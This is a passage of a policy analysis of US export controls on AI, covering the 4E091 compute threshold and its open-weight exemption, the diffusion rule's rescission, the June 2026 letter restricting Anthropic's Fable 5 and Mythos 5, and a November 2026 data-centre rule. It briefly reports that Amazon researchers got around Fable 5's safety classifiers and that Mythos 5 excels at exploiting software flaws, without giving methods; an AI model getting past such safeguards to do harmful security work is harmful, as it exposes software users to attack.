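A developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on data written by a large one, which can give the small model much of the large one's ability with far less computing. The bureau therefore required developers to count the operations spent on writing that data toward the threshold if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train that model as well.

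Suppose a company trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on text generated by its own private model. The private model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and generating the text took another 10^24. Each model alone is below the threshold, but the small model's count includes all three figures, which total 1.21 × 10^26, so it falls under the entry. Since this counting rule applied only to unpublished data, the company could apparently have avoided counting the additional operations by posting the text online.

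### Four questions for an exporter

An exporter had to work through four questions about a model:

1. Did it take 10^26 or more operations to train? If not, the entry did not cover it.
2. Has the developer published the weights, as section 734.7 of the regulations defines publishing? If so, the entry did not cover it.
3. Did the developer build it from a model with published weights? If so, it was exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference number, whichever was higher.
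4. Did its training use fewer operations than somebody would need, with the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model? If so, it was exempt.

The reference number in the third question seems to be the number of operations in the fourth, but the text is ambiguous. It refers only to the operations "defined in Note 2", and the entry has two notes numbered 2, one of which explains how to count operations in general.

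Accounts of the allowance for additional training also differ. The bureau's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent. A law firm's alert, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, gives 10^25 or 10 percent. The entry, the part with legal force, gives 2.5 × 10^25 and 25 percent.

Some hypothetical models show how the questions work together. Suppose the most advanced published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it with the best published methods would take the same number.

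| Invented model | Training operations | Did it need a licence under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, trained from scratch | 9 × 10^25 | No, because it is below 10^26 |
| The most advanced published model | 2 × 10^26 | No, because its weights are published |
| Closed model built from that published model with 4 × 10^25 more operations | 2.4 × 10^26 | No, because the additional training is below 25 percent of 2 × 10^26, which is 5 × 10^25 |
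| Closed model, trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, because it used fewer than 2 × 10^26 |
| Closed model, trained from scratch | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |

The law firm warned in its alert that whether an open-weight model counted as published, and was therefore exempt, could depend on its licence terms. The model's status could also affect other companies, because 4E091 used published models to set the threshold for closed ones.

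### A threshold that rose with open releases

Suppose another company publishes a stronger model, one that would take 5 × 10^26 operations to match. The closed model in the last row of the table, at 3 × 10^26, would then no longer need a licence under 4E091, even though the model itself had not changed.

The bureau reasoned that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model if they can download a better one. It also wanted to reduce the rule's burden on companies that sell closed models, which would otherwise have needed licences to export models weaker than those their competitors were giving away.

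The threshold was the compute that other developers would need to match the best open model, which could differ from the compute used to train it. If an open developer inefficiently used 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model that others could match with 1.5 × 10^26, the threshold was 1.5 × 10^26. If an open developer used unpublished techniques to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and everyone else would need 2 × 10^26 to match it, the threshold was 2 × 10^26. The threshold could rise, but the bureau specified that it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so it would not fall if researchers later published a method that halved the compute needed to match the best open model.

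American officials had issued a new rule each time they raised the old MTOPS threshold, but the threshold in 4E091 rose automatically when someone published a better model. The entry did not limit this to American releases, so a Chinese company could apparently have raised the American threshold by posting its model's weights online.

This was a clever way to build foreign availability into a list entry, but it did not quite do what the bureau said it would. The introduction to the rule promised to release closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The entry compared only numbers of operations, although the bureau itself believed that closed developers had private methods that produced more capable models with the same amount of computing. A company whose methods were twice as efficient as anything published could have spent 1.9 × 10^26 operations on a model well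 ahead of every open one. Under the table's assumptions, it could then have exported the weights without a licence because it had used fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations.

The test also required someone to decide which published model was the most advanced, according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and to estimate how much computing it would take to match it. Developers could do this themselves using guidance from the bureau, or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, if those agencies had published any. Otherwise they could ask the bureau to classify the model. This took much more work than multiplying three numbers from a chip's data sheet, as a chip exporter does, and two honest companies could easily have reached different answers.

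### Who could have the weights

Exporters needed a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country. The bureau would apply a presumption of approval to applications for 18 destinations: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It would apply a presumption of refusal to all others. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a Polish company faced the same presumption of refusal as a Brazilian one.

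The bureau gave two reasons for the presumption of denial. A single leak could give a terrorist organisation permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and the leaked weights would be difficult to contain because people can copy them with ordinary computers.

Many transfers within the favoured group would not have needed a licence application. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization covered recipients headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 destinations. If they took specified security measures, they could have received the weights at home or at their sites elsewhere, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

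Where a company was headquartered mattered more than where its computers were. An American developer could keep a copy of its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but it could not use the exception to give a copy to a Brazilian bank or to that bank's London office.

The bureau also relaxed the limits on sharing controlled technology with foreign staff. These limits had been awkward for geospatial software firms in 2020. Under the 2025 rule, an Indian engineer at an American AI company could work with the weights without a licence, and so could foreign employees of companies based in the favoured destinations.

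The diffusion rule also required an American licence for some weights produced abroad. It did so by adding a *foreign direct product rule*, a type of rule the United States uses to claim authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. The new rule covered weights that met the description in 4E091 if the developer had trained the model on chips or servers from the American control list. The bureau argued that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with American technology.

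For example, a French company that trained a closed model in Marseille with 3 × 10^26 operations on listed Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a firm in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware would not have removed this requirement.

Two further provisions covered rented computing power. If an American cloud company was training a covered model for a customer whose parent company was outside the favoured group, the bureau told it to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. Companies in favoured destinations that bought advanced chips under the exception had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. The threshold in 4E091 therefore also limited how much computing power these companies could rent to outsiders, and raising it would presumably have relaxed that limit.

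The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The Brazilian bank could not easily have obtained the weights, but it could have sent the same model a million questions a day. The bureau wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

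### Why 10^26, and which models reached it

The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of weights and the amounts of training data and compute. Researchers disagree about how best to divide a given amount of compute between weights and data, but the bureau found a general consensus that more compute makes a model of the same design perform better. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

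Training compute also has a practical advantage, since developers budget it before they start training. A company could know that a planned model would cross the 10^26 threshold months before anyone could test what the model did.

The bureau gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Weights of models below it were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have been ineffective. The bureau also reported that government experts expected the next generation of models, those trained with 10^26 operations, to make it significantly easier to threaten American security, including by helping with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The first reason resembles the old practice of setting computer thresholds just above what was on sale. The second concerns harm, but it is a forecast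 about models that experts had not yet been able to test.

When the rule came out, no model was publicly known to have reached the threshold, so officials were in effect writing an entry for models that companies had yet to finish. The law firm's alert reported that the bureau did not believe any existing model met the criteria, though it expected the most advanced models to do so soon. The rule itself states only that no open-weight model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations.

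### Why the bureau left open weights alone

In one sense, the exemption for open weights required no decision, because the note in 4E091 applies the existing section 734.7. To control open weights, officials would have had to amend that section, as they did in 2020 for files used to make guns.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also defended the exemption on its merits. It judged that the most advanced open-weight models were less powerful than the most advanced closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and lacked the better private methods of closed developers. It also decided that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now".

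The bureau saw benefits in work by people who could not negotiate with a leading AI company. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and develop defences against attacks. Small firms use them to build products that large developers lack the expertise to make, and the bureau gave translation apps as an example. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model for dangers themselves. With a closed model, only the developer, the partners it negotiates with and anyone who steals the weights can use them.

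The bureau relied on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report published on 30 July 2024 by another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. In the diffusion rule, the bureau repeated that the government would keep monitoring open-weight models and consider a response if the risks increased.

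Neither the entry nor the bureau's explanation specified what would count as increased danger. Developers could not tell from the rule how capable an open model would have to be before officials stopped exempting it, and officials had not committed to basing that decision on any particular evidence.

### The objection to the exemption

The obvious objection to the exemption is that the bureau's reason for controlling closed weights applies even more strongly to open ones. The bureau feared that a single leak would put a model permanently beyond anyone's control. Publishing the weights does this immediately and makes them available to everyone, whereas someone who steals a closed model may keep it private.

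The exemption also produced odd results for individual companies. The French company in Marseille needed an American licence to sell its model to one Brazilian customer, under a contract that could require secure storage and deletion, but it could post the same file publicly without a licence, even though the Chinese army could then download it. The 2015 proposal on intrusion software would likewise have made it easier to publish a flaw than to report it privately.

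Leading developers seem unlikely to publish their weights just to avoid export licensing. Training an advanced model costs a great deal, the bureau described weights as "the most valuable and closely guarded elements" of AI models, and these companies make their money by selling access to their best models. Publishing may be more attractive to a company that is somewhat behind and hopes to win users by releasing its weights, or to one whose government wants to weaken American competitors.

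The bureau's claim that no open-weight model had reached 10^26 operations is a better reply. If that was true, a control on open weights at that level would have stopped nothing in January 2025, and it would have made researchers and small firms uncertain about what they could publish. The exemption gave up very little control at first. But the rule made no provision for when the claim stopped being true. If a developer had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the entry would have exempted that model and weaker closed models as well.

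Exempting closed models weaker than the best open model makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead over rival countries, since there is little point in guarding an ability that everybody can download. The bureau did want to preserve American leadership, but it also wanted to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. For that purpose, a dangerous open model is the worst outcome, and releasing weaker closed models afterwards does little extra damage because terrorists already have something better. The harm comes from the first open release, which 4E091 gave officials no way to prevent.

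One legal argument for the exemption is that the government might have lost in court if it had controlled published weights, as the encryption cases suggest. But *Junger* concerned source code and does not settle the question for weights. Hardly anyone reads a file of several hundred billion numbers to learn an idea, so in that respect weights are more like the machine-ready gun files than Bernstein's four pages of code, though researchers do study weights directly to learn how models work. The bureau did not mention the First Amendment in its reasons for the exemption.

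On balance, the exemption was reasonable in January 2025, when the bureau knew of no open model that a control would have covered. The rule's more serious fault was that it had no test for when the exemption should end.

### Unenforced, then withdrawn

Industry's first objections were mostly about hardware, not open weights. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, thought the chip controls could break up global supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. He urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw the rule. Ned Finkle, a vice president of Nvidia, complained that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs.

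The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until it was rescinded. As a result, no developer faced enforcement for exporting weights without a licence under 4E091.

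Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. The bureau was criticising the whole framework, including its chip allocations and validated data centres.

Removing the text took another year and a half. The bureau sent a final rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted around the middle of the year that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The code therefore still included a worldwide licence requirement for 4E091, which the bureau had promised not to enforce.

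The way the bureau suspended the rule caused a separate dispute. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO in November 2025 to determine whether the press release announcing the planned rescission was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act would have required the bureau to send it to Congress before it took effect. Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The bureau maintained its policy of not enforcing the rule until it issued a replacement.

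Leaving the unenforced rule in place also confused exporters about an older licence requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement from one section of the regulations to another, and after the bureau stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). The bureau reminded them in May 2026 that it did.

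The diffusion rule formally ended in November 2026 with an interim final rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The bureau announced the new rule on 15 November and filed it for public inspection the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published and took effect on 19 November.

It mainly concerns the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres by companies from China and other embargoed countries, but it also rescinds the diffusion rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau deleted the foreign direct product rule for model weights, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception and ECCN 4E091. The firm lists no replacement entry for weights.

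The government has not given a public reason for dropping the weights control in particular. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips, servers and remote computing but does not mention model weights. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

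## End-use catch-all controls and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US Commerce Department put two AI models under export control without using a list entry, five months before it deleted ECCN 4E091, which it had never enforced. It did so in a letter to their American developer, Anthropic, and relied partly on a catch-all control, which can apply to unlisted items.

### How a catch-all works

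An exporter can usually apply a list entry by reading a data sheet, but applying a catch-all control requires knowing something about the customer. Governments use catch-alls because weapons programmes also need ordinary pumps, valves and computers, and listing them all would make much of industrial trade subject to licensing.

The Australia Group's transfer guidelines include a catch-all control on unlisted items that may be used in chemical or biological weapons. An exporter needs a licence if officials tell them that a buyer may use an item for this purpose. An exporter who already knows that an item is intended for such weapons must tell the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence.

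Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, works similarly but covers more uses. It applies to nuclear weapons and missiles as well as chemical and biological weapons, and to military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, such as making or maintaining weapons there. A German firm may normally sell an ordinary lathe abroad without a licence, but Article 4 can require one if the buyer is a shell factory in an embargoed country.

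The rules have three possible triggers:

- *Being informed.* Officials tell the exporter that a sale carries a risk. The exporter then needs a licence, whatever it believes about the customer.
- *Knowledge.* The exporter finds out about the forbidden use itself. Under Article 4 it must notify the authorities and wait for their decision. Under most American catch-alls it needs a licence straight away, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.
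- *Suspicion.* EU member states may pass national laws that require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspecting a forbidden use. A firm can therefore have a stricter duty in one member state than in another.

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the EAR. Some apply to every item under the regulations, including unlisted goods classed as EAR99, and others apply to a narrower set. Part 744 also contains the rules for the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need special scrutiny. The government has already judged these customers, so the exporter only has to check whether a customer's name is on the list.

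For everyone else, exporters look for *red flags*, signs that a buyer may have a forbidden use in mind. A customer might be vague about what a product is for, order a machine that its business has no use for, or turn down the installation and training that most buyers want. Exporters can generally rely on what the customer says unless they see a red flag. If they see one, they have to look into it, and if the explanation is unsatisfactory, they should apply for a licence or drop the sale. They can't avoid this duty by telling sales staff not to ask questions, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the bureau added eight red flags in a single chip rule in December 2024.

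A catch-all control shifts much of the work of identifying risky exports from regulators to sellers. A large chipmaker has lawyers for this, but a small machine shop may not, and neither can easily detect a buyer who lies well.

### Letters to a single company

The American government often uses an *is-informed letter* to tell a single company that it needs a licence for the transactions the letter describes. One such letter stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025. According to the National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's own filing to the American securities regulator, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed in July 2025, again without a public document.

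Officials can send such a letter quickly, without first defining a whole class of products. But other companies can't read the letter to find out where the limit is. A rival chipmaker with a product much like the H20 would have had to guess from Nvidia's filing whether its own chip would be restricted next.

A letter also avoids some of the procedure that applies to rules. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement suspending the AI diffusion rule was a rule that the bureau should have submitted to Congress. A letter to one company probably would not have to be submitted, because the Congressional Review Act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties.

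### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful computer security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defending computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept the weights of both models, and customers used the models over the internet.

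The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the weakness was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not previously told it of a national security threat. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

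Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required an individual licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos or Fable models. The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

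US export law generally treats citizens, permanent residents and some refugees as US persons and everyone else as foreign, even if they live in the United States. So the order applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as to one in Toronto. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who were working on the models that week.

The order restricted access based on who the user was, and it did not forbid Anthropic to serve American users. But the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A lathe manufacturer knows its customer's name and address before it ships anything, whereas anyone could sign up for Anthropic's product, and the government had asked the company to tell foreign users from American ones within hours.

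### Exemptions, then withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations listed in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in force.

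Officials had therefore released the model with fewer safeguards first. This sequence makes more sense as a control on users than as a response to danger in the model itself, because officials could check a hundred named institutions one at a time, while Fable 5's users were the general public.

In a third letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The order had lasted 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) notes. The letter set out what Anthropic had agreed to do in return, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

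- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a request,
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models,
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks, in over 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon had reported. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which go to an older model instead. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the order. The commitment on future models had little to do with repairing one weakness in Fable 5. Officials could obtain that commitment because they were negotiating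 with one company whose main product was switched off, and a list entry would not have given them that leverage.

The legal control ended for both models on 30 June, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited. Lutnick announced that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Anthropic posted on 1 July that access to both was restored. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, however, and when the control ended Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The National Law Review's report later in July that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions describes these restrictions on access, not a continuing licence requirement.

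| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons; Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence required for more than 100 approved American institutions |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| July | Open to the public, with stricter safeguards | Still limited in practice to approved American institutions |

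So officials still influenced who could use Mythos 5 after giving up the legal power they had used to control it. Similarly, on 26 June, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved partners, at the government's request. No public account mentions an export control letter to OpenAI.

### The legal grounds

According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, one of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter of 12 June was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. That section allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

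The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, a catch-all for military intelligence. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports of any item under the regulations. The bureau must find an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence user or use in a country the section covers, such as China or Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this risk for the Anthropic models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

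Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the use of these powers was new in several ways:

1. *The controlled item.* ECCN 4E091 had covered the weights of a model. The June letter covered the models themselves. The statute defines "technology" as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.
2. *The controlled act.* Anthropic's customers send requests to its computers and get answers back, and never receive the model. The bureau had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau did not have this power.
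3. *The countries.* Section 744.22 concerns particular countries. The letter used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, including people in Britain or Japan.

The second point is probably the most serious. Even the AI diffusion rule had put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, but in June 2026 officials cut off customers who had only ever had that kind of access.

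The department might defend the order by arguing that sophisticated answers from a model can contain controlled technology. For example, a working attack program written for a foreign user is closer to a transfer of software than a summary of a novel is. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which the bureau was trying to control dangerous outputs rather than claim authority over AI models in general. But the letter required a licence for all access by foreign persons, including for harmless tasks such as writing a wedding speech.

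Section 4817 provides for an interagency process and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process before he identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the criteria for lifting the order.

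Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The order's withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide, so the legal theory behind the letter remains largely untested.

### What the two sides argued

Anthropic objected to the order on the day it arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It said developers would have to stop releasing new models if a narrow weakness were enough reason to recall one. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

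Anthropic later tested other models and reports that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 because of this weakness kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The House members had asked the department whether it had judged all models by the same standard and, if so, to provide the evaluations.

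The government's case is stronger for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. Foreign alternatives were also weaker at this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July. The task was to exploit 41 known flaws in widely used browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is more relevant to a model like Mythos 5 than to Fable 5 as the public used it.

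Semafor reported that the government was also concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Fortune, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. If officials were mainly worried about one partner, section 744.22 was a much better fit, and a letter naming that partner would have dealt with the problem without affecting anyone else's access.

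A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the government's speed, pointing out that it had taken only two weeks to address its concerns. Is-informed letters are well suited to acting quickly. If Amazon's discovery had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5 to the public, a rule that took a year to write would have come too late to help.

At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback, although they think this fallback is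 more politically vulnerable than people assume.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that export control law fits AI models poorly. The law assumes that an identifiable item passes from one party to another, but a model on the internet is a service that anyone can call at any time. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also unhappy with the arrangement for GPT-5.6 and did not think this kind of government access process should become "the long-term default".

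The biggest flaw in the June order was that it didn't show other developers what level of ability or kind of weakness, beyond the case of Fable 5, would make officials act again. Mayer Brown suggests that once the bureau knows which technical parameters concern it, it could publish a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, which it had used for geospatial software. Publishing an entry would be slower than sending a letter, but every developer could read it.

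### A catch-all joined to a number

In November 2026 the bureau published section 744.24 of the EAR, a catch-all control on data centres that was much easier for other companies to read. It is part of the interim final rule that also ended the AI diffusion rule.

The problem it addresses grew out of the chip controls. American rules kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China.

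Under section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and it applies wherever the data centre is.

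The set amount is 12,000,000 in *aggregate total processing performance*, the measure from chip entry 3A090 added up over all the chips the customer can use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 per chip.

Suppose a data centre in Japan has 10,000 H200 chips and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. The customer gets about 8 million, and the control does not apply. If the customer later rents 800 chips, it gets about 12.8 million, and the operator needs authorisation from the bureau even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau treats the change to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, and the operator is liable even if it had no part in importing the chips.

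The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model. At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. WilmerHale notes that the AI diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold amount of computing power in a small order without a licence. The bureau therefore seems to want control over Chinese companies' ordinary use of advanced chips as well as their largest training runs.

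The rule also deals with a version of the old cluster problem. Adjusted peak performance rates such a cluster by its fastest server, but section 744.24 adds up the computing power a customer gets across *linked data centres*, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but it could not combine them for one large training run without linking the sites.

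This control requires exporters to find out more than most catch-alls do. According to the National Law Review (2026), the bureau expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. An American server manufacturer may have to ask a Japanese operator about the parent company of a customer the manufacturer has never dealt with. The control also covers access through an intermediary, so the exporter may need to ask about the customers of the data centre's customers.

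The one notable exception is for data centres whose restricted customers use the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, the kind of tool that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau, and the exception excludes systems that generate new content.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the restricted companies got 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence to continue. The bureau also claims that an older rule already covered some of these arrangements. Since October 2023 the regulations had required a licence for advanced chips going to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China. The bureau now interprets this to include cases where such a company has remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power.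 The National Law Review's toaster article says this will surprise many companies that thought renting was legal.

Like the June letter, the new control raises doubt about the bureau's authority. The bureau had previously advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside the regulations, and the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. The bureau's authority is somewhat clearer here, because section 744.24 applies to physical chips that the regulations clearly cover and restricts what their owners may do with them. Anthropic's case involved no such item, since the company's customers received only answers.

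The numerical threshold makes the rule more predictable than a pure catch-all. A small Chinese company that rents 50 chips is clearly below it, and the data centre does not need to investigate what the company does with them. The threshold applies only to the restricted group, whereas a pure threshold would have applied equally to a Japanese bank and a Chinese military contractor. But the bureau kept the power to inform companies, individually or by amending the regulations, that particular shipments carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted use, so an exporter that has checked its customer and found nothing can still receive a letter.

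## Which list features carry over to an open-release rule

The November 2026 rule on data centres works only because an exporter can find out who rents the chips. A developer who posts a model's weights on a public website can't find out who receives them, since anyone can download the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The features of the control lists all assume an ordinary sale, so each one needs checking for whether it relies on parts of a sale that a public download lacks.

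### Four conditions behind an export licence

An ordinary licensing decision depends on four conditions:

1. *A measurable property.* Somebody can establish what the item is or does before it leaves the country.
2. *An identified recipient.* The exporter can name the person or company that will get it.
3. *The power to refuse or revoke.* Officials can stop the transfer, or stop later shipments if they change their minds.
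4. *Restraint by other suppliers.* Competitors abroad don't simply sell the buyer the same thing.

Suppose a German firm wants to sell ten precise milling machines to a company in Turkey. Officials can check the machines' accuracy on a data sheet and investigate the company. If they learn something alarming after two machines have shipped, they can stop the other eight. Most other makers the company could turn to are subject to the same list entry.

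If the firm were instead posting model weights, it could still test the model first, so the first condition would still hold. The second would not. The third would hold only in part because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses, officials can forbid a release before it happens but cannot recall it. The fourth would be much harder to meet, because a single developer anywhere could supply everyone by publishing a comparable model, whereas a rival toolmaker that ignores the list still has to build and ship each machine.

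The devices differ in how much they lose:

| Device | What it mainly relies on in ordinary trade | What open release leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter threshold | A measurable property, then a recipient whom officials can judge | The measurement, but nobody to judge |
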